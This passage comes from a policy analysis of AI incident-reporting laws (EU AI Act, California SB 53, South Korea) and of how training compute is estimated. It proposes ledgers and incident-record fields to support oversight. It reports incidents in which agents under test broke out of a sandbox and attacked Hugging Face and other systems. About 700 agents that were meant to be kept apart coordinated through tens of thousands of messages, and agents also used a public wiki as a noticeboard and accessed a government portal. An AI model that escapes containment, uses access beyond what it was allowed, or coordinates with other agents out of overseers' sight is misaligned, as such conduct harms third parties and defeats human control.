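Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which usually means models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires the incident to lead directly or indirectly to one of four harms:

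- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) argues that a reporting duty is enforceable only if it has a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline.

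The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, sets deadlines for signatories' first reports: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. The European Commission's reporting template of November 2025 follows the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

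These reports should be more detailed than California's. Ezell and colleagues quote the Code's third draft, which committed signatories to describe the chain of events as far as they can reconstruct it and to analyse root causes, including the model outputs that contributed. With this detail, a researcher could identify the incidents a particular rule was meant to prevent. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also makes clear that filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to file.

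Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The general deadline is 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the deadline runs from when the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A provider that investigates slowly may therefore report later without missing the deadline, so evaluators also need the date the provider linked the incident to its system.

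The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73 of the AI Act. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Schwab and colleagues nevertheless count Article 73 as binding and in force. They find that the Omnibus did not change Article 73's deadlines but directed one class of providers to report to the AI Office instead of national authorities. The Omnibus seems to have kept the reporting duty while postponing most of the rules for the systems that duty covers. Few reports are likely before December 2027, and a jump after that date would be weak evidence that the systems had become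 more dangerous.

The Commission's draft guidance explains the definition of a serious incident for Article 73 only, as Freshfields points out, so it does not settle what frontier developers must report under Article 55. It also deals poorly with incidents that several systems cause together. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that a single system causes an incident in a single occurrence. The paper cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose, without anyone having arranged it. In a case like that, each company involved might reasonably decide that it had nothing to report.

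### Why counts of reporting laws differ

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* finds that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and (from 2027) New York had mandated AI-specific incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues, using data from the end of July, count 27 operative reporting provisions in twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States. These findings conflict much less than they seem to, because Schwab and colleagues include recommendations as well as duties and can count several provisions from one jurisdiction.

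Only nine of the 27 provisions apply to companies that provide AI models or systems, and only three of those nine, all in EU law, are binding and in force. The rest of the 27 include guidance, a Brazilian bill that has been before the legislature for more than three years, and rules for public bodies to report to other parts of the same state. None of India's five provisions applies to providers. South Korea has a binding AI law with a compute threshold, but its only incident provision is voluntary guidance for financial companies. Schwab and colleagues conclude that outside the EU, no provider in their sample has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

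The one real disagreement left is whether any other jurisdiction encourages voluntary reporting. The framework paper says none does, but the guidance that Schwab and colleagues found in South Korea and Australia suggests otherwise. For a study of frontier developers, though, the relevant laws are those of the EU and three US states, and only one of those states is already collecting reports.

### OpenAI's reports to the European Commission

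The incidents of 2026 were the first serious test of Article 55. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own and said it had learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. If Hugging Face had not detected and disclosed the attack, OpenAI might not have known there was an incident to report.

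The Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it of its cyber incident, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Commission officials later told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to file the report. Fischer and Presta observe that the attack arguably caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

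The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a Commission official has also argued that the Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market, though specialists doubt that it covers these incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable but future ones may not be. If so, developers could have to report one breakout but not a similar one, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous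 they were.

Two other OpenAI incidents show that the record is already inconsistent. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for developers, as a noticeboard. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). On 7 September, ABC Color also reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed that the Commission received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

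Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report, or Euractiv may have missed a late filing. There is no public register that would settle the question.

In the other incident, independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that it had received no formal report. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

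OpenAI therefore reported one or two of these three incidents, and it may not have been legally obliged to report any of them. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. It will probably broaden that interpretation under pressure. By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. The AI Office then judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers Anthropic. As of October, the Commission had not found a breach of the Act.

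If companies now report more incidents out of caution, a researcher comparing 2026 with 2027 will see a rise that comes partly from the investigation. Adding a field to the template for whether the company considers the report mandatory or voluntary could reduce this problem. The Commission should also keep a dated list of changes in its interpretation, so that researchers can separate reports filed before and after each change.

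### Why harm is a poor trigger

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the EU and California mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm is confirmed. Developers often can't confirm harm because it happens outside their systems. For example, a developer may detect the theft of a model's weights at once, but SB 53 doesn't require it to report the theft alone, and it may never learn that the thief later used the model to hurt someone.

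Whether a breakout causes harm also depends on luck and on the target's defences. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but a small hospital might not have. A count of only harmful incidents therefore partly measures the security of other organisations, which can improve or worsen without any change by the developers.

Harmful incidents are also rare, which makes a rule's effects hard to detect. Suppose developers have 100 breakouts a year, two of which injure somebody, and a new rule halves both numbers. A fall from two injuries to one could easily be chance, but a fall from 100 breakouts to 50 would be very unlikely to happen by chance if breakouts occur independently. Evaluators still need both counts, because some rules reduce harm only after a breakout has begun. Better emergency shutdowns, for example, might prevent most of the injuries but none of the breakouts, and the number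 of breakouts alone would not show that improvement.

The difference in numbers could be very large. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour across frontier labs. Yet Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. California's first annual total could therefore be close to zero, in which case a later safety rule could barely reduce it.

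The EU's Code of Practice defines near misses, but Schwab and colleagues find that a provider has to act on one only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss materially undermines its safety case for the model. Even then, the AI Office would learn of it soonest through an update to the provider's safety documents rather than an incident report. South Korea's financial guidance has a simpler trigger, a concern that an incident may occur, but companies don't have to follow it.

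According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants California to expand SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. A trigger based on the word "could" would cover failed attempts.

### What evaluators can expect from the reports

The table leaves out Article 73, since it covers high-risk systems rather than frontier models as such.

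| Evaluation need | California | New York and Illinois | EU, Article 55 and Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Reports since January 2026 | Reports from January 2027 and January 2028 | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Exposure | Not among the four required fields | No requirement known | No requirement known |
| Near misses | Only deception of the developer | Essentially the same definition as California | Only if the provider judges them material |
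| Stable identifiers | Not among the four required fields | No requirement known | The model involved, but no incident number shared with other regimes |
| Researcher access | No dedicated route; anonymised annual totals from 2027 | No dedicated route known | No duty to publish reports |

The report by Bommasani and colleagues that laid the groundwork for California's SB 53 called adverse event reporting a critical first step towards assessing the costs and benefits of regulation with data. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, is also favourable, but adds that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

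California's Office of Emergency Services could probably add an incident number and a model version to its form without new legislation, because the four fields in SB 53 appear to be a minimum. It could also invite large developers to include quarterly agent-hours in their summaries of internal risk. Requiring developers to report breakouts that hurt nobody would take an amendment.

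## Recording training compute

Training compute is easier to record than incidents because developers schedule large training runs and pay for every hour of them. But developers have to estimate the total in FLOP, and two careful engineers can produce estimates for the same run that fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

### Two ways to estimate a run

Engineers can estimate compute from the model or from the chips. Estimating from the model is simplest for a dense transformer, a common design for language models in which every parameter helps to process every token. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or fragments of words that a model reads.) The usual approximation is

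C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Estimating from the chips uses

C = N × L × H × U

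N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, and H is a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve on average. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act give both formulas. Providers may use any method whose result they judge accurate to within 30%.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4×10^11 parameters on 4×10^13 tokens. The formula based on the model gives 9.6×10^25 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^26. If the developer uses 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, the chips perform 2×10^19 FLOP per second in total and the run takes about 56 days.

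Suppose an analyst knows the number of chips, their speed and the 56 days, but has to guess the utilisation. The estimate is 8.4×10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation and 1.08×10^26 at 45%, which is over the threshold.

The Commission also had to guess the utilisation in one of its worked examples. It knew from the model's documentation that training took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and it assumed a utilisation of 50%. This gave 6.5×10^23 FLOP, but 40% would have given 5.3×10^23.

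Even a measured utilisation can inflate the compute estimate if it includes repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can raise the work from 6 operations per parameter and token to about 8. The Commission lets providers leave out this repeated work. If the developer in the example repeated all of it, the chips would run at 53% of peak speed, of which 40 percentage points would count. Entering 53% in the formula would give 1.28×10^26 FLOP instead of 9.6×10^25.

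A developer knows how many parameters and tokens it used, so for a dense model it should rely on the first formula and check the result against the chip-based estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the two methods, identifies complex architectures as a difficulty and points to a need for standardised methods. In a sparse model, for instance, each token passes through only some of the parameters. If a model has 2×10^12 parameters but uses a tenth of them for each token, putting the full number into the formula overstates its compute tenfold.

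### What to count

Developers build a modern model in several stages, and the training compute they report depends on which stages they count. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some large exceptions.

**Reinforcement learning** uses compute both to generate the model's attempts at a task and to train the model on some of them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, while training on one takes about 6. Suppose the model in the example generates 10^13 tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on a tenth of them. The training adds 2.4×10^24 FLOP, for a total of 9.84×10^25. Generating the attempts adds another 8×10^24, which brings the total to 1.06×10^26, over the threshold. The Commission's counting rules don't specifically mention generating these attempts, but it contributes to the model's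 capabilities, so the compute it uses should count. The rules exclude the compute used to train reward models, which are separate models that score the attempts.

**Synthetic data** is material that a model generates for use in training. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But it doesn't have to count publicly accessible synthetic data, so it could lower its total by publishing the data.

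In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a parent model. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the parent, so a small model can have a low total even if much of its ability comes from a very large training run. But including that compute would count the same run again for every model distilled from the parent. If the record links the two models, evaluators can calculate either total, depending on their question.

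Fine-tuning a model may add little compute and still change what the model does. Under the EU rules, the new version's total includes the compute used to train any weights it inherits. An evaluator who adds up the totals of five versions would therefore count the original run five times, unless the record shows which compute was new.

Abandoned training runs use compute, but most would not count towards any model, because the Commission excludes compute that helps only through lessons people learn from it. These runs still matter for studying a chip shortage, since developers might respond by abandoning more runs or starting fewer speculative ones.

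**Numerical precision.** Chips can store each number in 16 bits, or in 8 or fewer, and they can often do about twice as many operations a second when the number of bits halves. The Commission counts all operations equally, so switching from 16 bits to 8 could nearly double a developer's reported compute with the same chips and hours. An evaluator who didn't know about the switch would think the developer had used more chips or run them for longer.

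Compute used to answer users' requests is not training compute, and the Commission also excludes evaluations. Developers should still record both separately. Some models reason at length before they answer, so extra compute at that stage can improve their results without further training. A developer short of chips may also train less to keep serving customers.

### Why one figure per model is a weakening measure

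More training compute used to be a fairly good sign of a more capable model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) examines an important exception. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI development, thinks that its final training run used less compute than that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was nevertheless better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. If OpenAI had continued its earlier trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

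Pre-training teaches a model to predict text from a huge collection, and post-training improves its performance on tasks, partly through reinforcement learning. Most developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer who spends $2 million on post-training can cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and depends on the test used to compare models.

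A researcher who used final-run compute to adjust for capability would therefore treat GPT-5 as the weaker model, and the adjustment would introduce an error. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes.

Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Both claims rest on press reports about OpenAI's spending. If they are roughly right, a rule that requires one figure per released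 model will miss most of the compute that a policy could affect.

### A ledger of runs

A better record is a ledger that lists every large run, whether or not it leads to a released model, and gives one total for the smaller runs. A cut-off of 10^24 FLOP would be reasonable. At the old ratio of 100 to 1 between pre-training and post-training compute, a model with 10^26 FLOP of pre-training would have received about 10^24 FLOP of post-training. A much higher cut-off could therefore miss post-training, the stage in which capabilities have recently improved most. Developers should combine related runs before applying the cut-off, or they could avoid an entry by splitting a run in two.

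| Field | What the developer enters | When | Error range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Run number; parent runs and models; resulting model versions | At the start, then after any change | Exact |
| Purpose | Pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, fine-tuning or experiment | At the start, then after any change | Exact |
| Dates and status | Start, pauses, restarts and end; whether completed or abandoned, and why | Quarterly | To the hour |
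| New compute | Low, central and high estimates in FLOP for each month | Quarterly | Within 10% |
| Model inputs | Total parameters and those used per token; tokens trained on; tokens generated | Quarterly | Within 5% |
| Hardware inputs | Chip types and chip-hours at each site; peak speed; utilisation; precision | Quarterly | Within 5% for chip-hours |
| Method | Formula, version of the counting rules, and any change in either | Quarterly | Exact |
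| Company total | Monthly chip-hours for large runs, small experiments, customers, the company's own use of models, and idle time | Quarterly | Within 5% |
| Plans | Large runs expected in the next six months, with dates and compute | Quarterly | Within 30% |

The narrower error ranges are judgements about how accurate developers could be using their own logs, not existing legal standards. The Commission's 30% error range is sensible for a run that has not finished. After a run ends, the developer has the token counts and chip logs, so the error should be smaller.

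For many evaluations, consistency matters more than accuracy. If a developer overstates its compute by 20% every quarter, its reported growth rate will still be correct. But if it assumes 35% utilisation one year and 45% the next, its reported compute will rise by 29% even if its actual compute hasn't changed. A developer that adopts a new method should therefore report under both methods for at least two quarters.

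The ledger needs to list every site because a single training run can use several. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the model needed more compute than was available in one cluster. Recording only the main site would understate the compute used in such a run, and if a grid failure at another site interrupted training, the ledger might not show why.

If a company reports its total compute, an authority can check that the parts add up and later compare them with cloud, chip and power records. The total also separates the company's own use of its models from its service to customers. California would need to divide the company's own use further to judge the proposed cap on compute for AI systems that do AI research.

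Quarterly filing is frequent enough for most studies, but a company should keep daily figures for several years in case of an abrupt event. The ledger reveals more than a single figure does, including planned runs and failed experiments. A competitor could learn a good deal about a developer's strategy from these, so the authority would have to keep most fields confidential.

### Compute as outcome, treatment or control

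Researchers use training compute as the outcome when they study whether a policy or shock reduced training. Suppose a two-week pause stops all of a developer's large runs. If its training compute is otherwise steady and it doesn't catch up afterwards, the total for a 13-week quarter falls by about 15%. Ordinary growth could easily hide that fall in a quarterly total, but daily figures would show it.

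A developer's plans provide a second estimate, besides its past trend, of how much compute it would have used without a policy. If a developer usually uses 80% of the compute it plans but uses only 50% after an export restriction, the difference is some evidence of an effect. This comparison works only with plans filed before anyone expected the restriction. Even those may be unreliable if developers inflate them to attract investors or to secure a larger allowance under a future cap.

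When researchers ask whether larger runs lead to more incidents, compute is the treatment, or suspected cause. Developers choose how large their runs are, and those with the largest may also have the best safety teams, so a simple correlation between compute and incidents would mix the effect of compute with the effect of safety teams. An outside shock to compute, such as the Texas grid pause, gives a better comparison.

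Random errors in recorded compute do more damage when compute is the treatment, because they pull the estimated effect towards zero. When compute is the outcome, they only make the estimate less precise. If the errors in a treatment have half the standard deviation of true compute across runs, a simple regression will understate the effect by a fifth.

Researchers can also use compute as a control variable by comparing models trained with similar amounts of it. For example, models released after a testing law may have used more compute than those released before it, and compute might affect incidents. But adjusting for compute can also remove part of the law's effect. If the law prevents incidents by leading developers to use less compute, researchers who compare models with equal compute will miss that benefit. It is safer to adjust for compute from before the law, or for plans that developers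 filed before they knew about it.

### Rules in the United States, the EU and South Korea

The nearest precedent for a ledger is a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024, which never took effect. It would have required quarterly reports from any company that was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The proposal also covered computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second (Federal Register, 2024). Reaching that speed would take 100,000 of the chips in the example, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation. The example's 50,000-chip cluster would have been exempt, although it could complete the same run in 58 days.

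Companies would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. A company that reported once and then had nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. Evaluators need such confirmations for compute as well as for incidents. The Bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

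The proposal had two weaknesses for evaluation. Its threshold applied to each training run, but the definition of a run in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) leaves unclear whether successive stages count as one. If they don't, a developer could use 1.5×10^26 operations in three equal stages without reporting any of them. The proposal also mainly covered future activity. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a response from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, asked that the first reports also cover earlier activity, which would have given evaluators a baseline, and that developers name the hardware used for each run.

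The proposal's legal basis was an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The department does not appear to have finalised the rule or formally withdrawn it, and FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists only the original proposal. However, the Bureau had already sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024. The answers may include the earliest official figures on US training compute, but the law prohibits publishing them unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

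The EU requires providers to notify the AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). When the duties began in August 2025, the European Commission also expected notifications from developers that were still training such models or planning to. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. They add up compute by model, so dividing the training into stages does not lower the total.

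These rules are better suited to deciding which models the law covers than to studying change over time. A notification records when a model reaches the threshold, but it does not create a quarterly series, and the developer's experiments and abandoned runs may never appear. The 30% margin also means that a provider whose true total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP could estimate 9×10^24 in good faith and conclude that it has nothing to notify. The Commission may also change its list of exclusions as technology develops, so each figure needs to be recorded with the version of the rules used to calculate it.

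South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its threshold is cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The system must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the duties apply only to models that meet all the criteria. A developer could therefore exceed 10^26 FLOP without being subject to the duties, so the absence of a Korean filing is weak evidence that a model was trained with less compute than the threshold.

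Covered operators must manage risks throughout a system's life. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that would require them to submit the results of their safety measures. Those submissions may help researchers identify when a safeguard began, but they do not record compute over time.

ZwillGen also gives the Korean threshold in operations "per second", although the threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed. Reaching 10^26 operations per second would take 100 billion of the chips in the example. A reporting form should print the unit beside the entry field and reject impossible values.

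### What is known about the compute of 2026 models

The public knows very little about the training compute of 2026 models. The EU treats the information it obtains while supervising providers as confidential, and the American reports would have been confidential too. Outsiders have to estimate training compute from chip counts, costs and guesses about utilisation.

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected fast-growing post-training to soon make up a large part of total training compute, after which developers could not expand it much further without substantially raising the total. It was less sure that they would find enough good training data and tasks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra but does not appear to have published a compute figure against which to check the prediction.

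Some 2025 models were probably trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 cost about $500 million. If an hour on one chip cost $2 to $3 and the chips performed like those in the example, that money would buy between 2.4×10^26 and 3.6×10^26 FLOP. Even half the lower figure would be above the threshold.

The South Korean government nevertheless believed in January 2026 that no current model met its bar for regulation, according to a report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The bar's two criteria other than compute may explain this. The government may also have lacked the reliable compute figures needed to know which models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

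## Recording incidents and the activity in which they occur

Counting incidents requires a rule for where each one begins and what it includes. Without such a rule, two developers with the same problems could file very different numbers of reports, such as one and several hundred.

### A rule for what makes one incident

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how far such counts can diverge. It arose from internal cybersecurity tests of several models, although OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to one unreleased research model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated on site for six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them took part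 in the attack.

This could count as one incident, because the agents worked together, or as about 700, because each agent broke the limits on its own run. Counting victims gives a third figure. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they accessed other third-party environments.

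Counting a breach by 700 agents as one incident or as 700 can outweigh any effect of a policy. Suppose developers had 20 other incidents in the same quarter and 20 in the next. The total falls from 21 to 20 if the breach counts once, and from 720 to 20 if it counts 700 times. A safety rule that began between the two quarters would seem to have done almost nothing under the first count and to have prevented 97% of incidents under the second. The larger count also looks more reliable than it is. If the 700 incidents were independent, chance would typically move the total by only about 4%, but a researcher can learn little more from 700 agents acting together than from a single case.

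In public databases, the number of entries can differ greatly from the number of incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched two databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two entries each summarised many cases. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and summaries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, finds that some patterns of incident are structurally ambiguous, so better fact-checking alone would not settle how to count them.

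A workable rule is to treat events as one incident if the agents involved communicated with each other, or if one agent used access that another had gained. If the same fault appears in deployments that had no contact, each occurrence is a separate incident, and the reports share a cause number. An incident closes after 30 days without a new event. The 30-day limit is arbitrary, but every developer has to use the same one.

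Nested identifiers then let researchers count at whichever level suits their question:

| Level | What gets a number | In the July breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | A fault or behaviour that may recur | The behaviour that led to the breakout |
| Incident | A connected set of events | One |
| Event | One organisation affected | Hugging Face, OpenAI itself, and any other organisation reached |
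| Agent run | One agent's session | About 700 |

Each event record lists the number of its incident, and each incident record lists the number of its cause. An agent that reached two organisations appears under both events with the same run number, so nobody counts it twice.

Researchers should measure incidents at more than one level, because a good policy can raise one count while lowering another. Suppose 700 agents take part in a single breakout one quarter. A new rule then stops agents from communicating, and the next quarter has 20 unconnected breakouts with one agent each. The number of incidents has risen twentyfold, but the number of agents involved has fallen by 97%.

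### What each record should contain

The record should name every model version involved and give its role, using the same version numbers as the ledger of training runs. Recording only "an OpenAI model" would not be enough for the July breach, since several models took part and the main one was never on sale.

An incident report should also give the setting (testing, internal use or public deployment) and list the safeguards that were active. OpenAI's models had reduced safeguards during the July breach. Without that detail, a researcher might take the breach as evidence that the protections on OpenAI's public products had failed.

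Recording which safeguards were active during incidents is useful only if developers also report how many hours their agents worked with and without each safeguard. Suppose a developer records six incidents in 3 million hours of agent work with a safeguard on, and four in half a million hours with it off. The rate is 2 incidents per million hours with the safeguard and 8 without it, but the counts alone would make the safeguard look useless.

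Incident reports need separate fields for the AI agent's conduct and any resulting harm. Conduct might be leaving a test environment, accessing a system without permission or deceiving staff, while harm might be an injury or a financial loss. A rule about test environments should change how often agents leave them, so evaluators need to be able to count those incidents whether or not harm follows.

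Severity is best recorded as facts: the number of organisations and people affected, hours of disruption, injuries and estimated cost. An authority can turn these into a score and recalculate it later if the scale changes, which it can't do if the reporter writes only "serious".

The near-miss field also needs care. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) separates a hazard, a dangerous condition in a system, from a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an agent with a password it should not have is a hazard. If the agent uses the password but reaches an empty database, that is a near miss.

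The field should have separate answers for interception and chance, because a yes-or-no box would leave out why no harm occurred. If a new safeguard works, somebody or something should intercept more near misses, and fewer incidents should cause harm. A run of luck would also reduce harm, but without the rise in interceptions.

Developers should fill in the near-miss field of an incident report while they still have the evidence. When coders applied such a field to 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, they marked 41 as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

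### Four dates

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. A useful record of such a case would include the dates on which the incident occurred, the developer detected it, staff escalated it to someone with authority to report it, and the developer reported it.

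Without the date of occurrence, a researcher would have to count the access in August or September, both of which are in the wrong quarter. If the researcher chose September, the access would seem to have happened after OpenAI's August pause in training, and it would count against any safeguards the company added during the pause.

OpenAI learned of the access in August, and the government learned of it in September. Without the detection date, nobody could tell how much of the delay came before OpenAI knew and how much came after. Better monitoring could shorten the first part, but a stricter reporting deadline could shorten only the second.

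The escalation date shows when managers learned of the incident. Without it, the gap between August and September could mean either that an engineer told nobody for weeks or that managers knew at once and took weeks to decide. A rule requiring staff to escalate within a day would help only in the first case.

Researchers can use the report date to estimate how complete their recent data are. Anyone counting June's incidents at the end of July would have missed this one. If 60% of past incidents reached the authority within three months, and it has 12 reports of June incidents by the end of September, it should expect about 20 in total. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses a correction of this kind for automated vehicles, where press-based reports reached the AI Incident Database an average of 170 days late.

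Recording only the month of each event is too imprecise to measure delays. If an incident occurred in June, was discovered in August and was reported in September, it was discovered 32 to 91 days after it occurred and reported 1 to 60 days after that. If the report was due within 15 days of discovery, it could have been on time or up to 45 days late.

The occurrence date of an incident needs a definition, because the Hugging Face breach could be dated to either May or July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. But the behaviour behind the breach emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In a study of a rule that began in June, the May date would put the breach before the rule and the July date would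 put it after. The occurrence date should be the date of the first action that would have been reportable by itself. Earlier warning signs can have their own entries under the same cause number.

The detection date is ambiguous too. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says that OpenAI was already investigating internally when it asked for its credentials to be cancelled, and that it learned only then that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Reports should give the detection date as the day staff first had evidence that something had gone wrong, and separately record the day they linked it to their own system.

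OpenAI's public statements show how a company could report an incident in stages. It disclosed its role on 21 July and posted updates on the same page on 29 July and 26 August (OpenAI, 2026). An official register would store these as three versions of one incident report, so researchers could see what the company believed on each date.

### Three published templates

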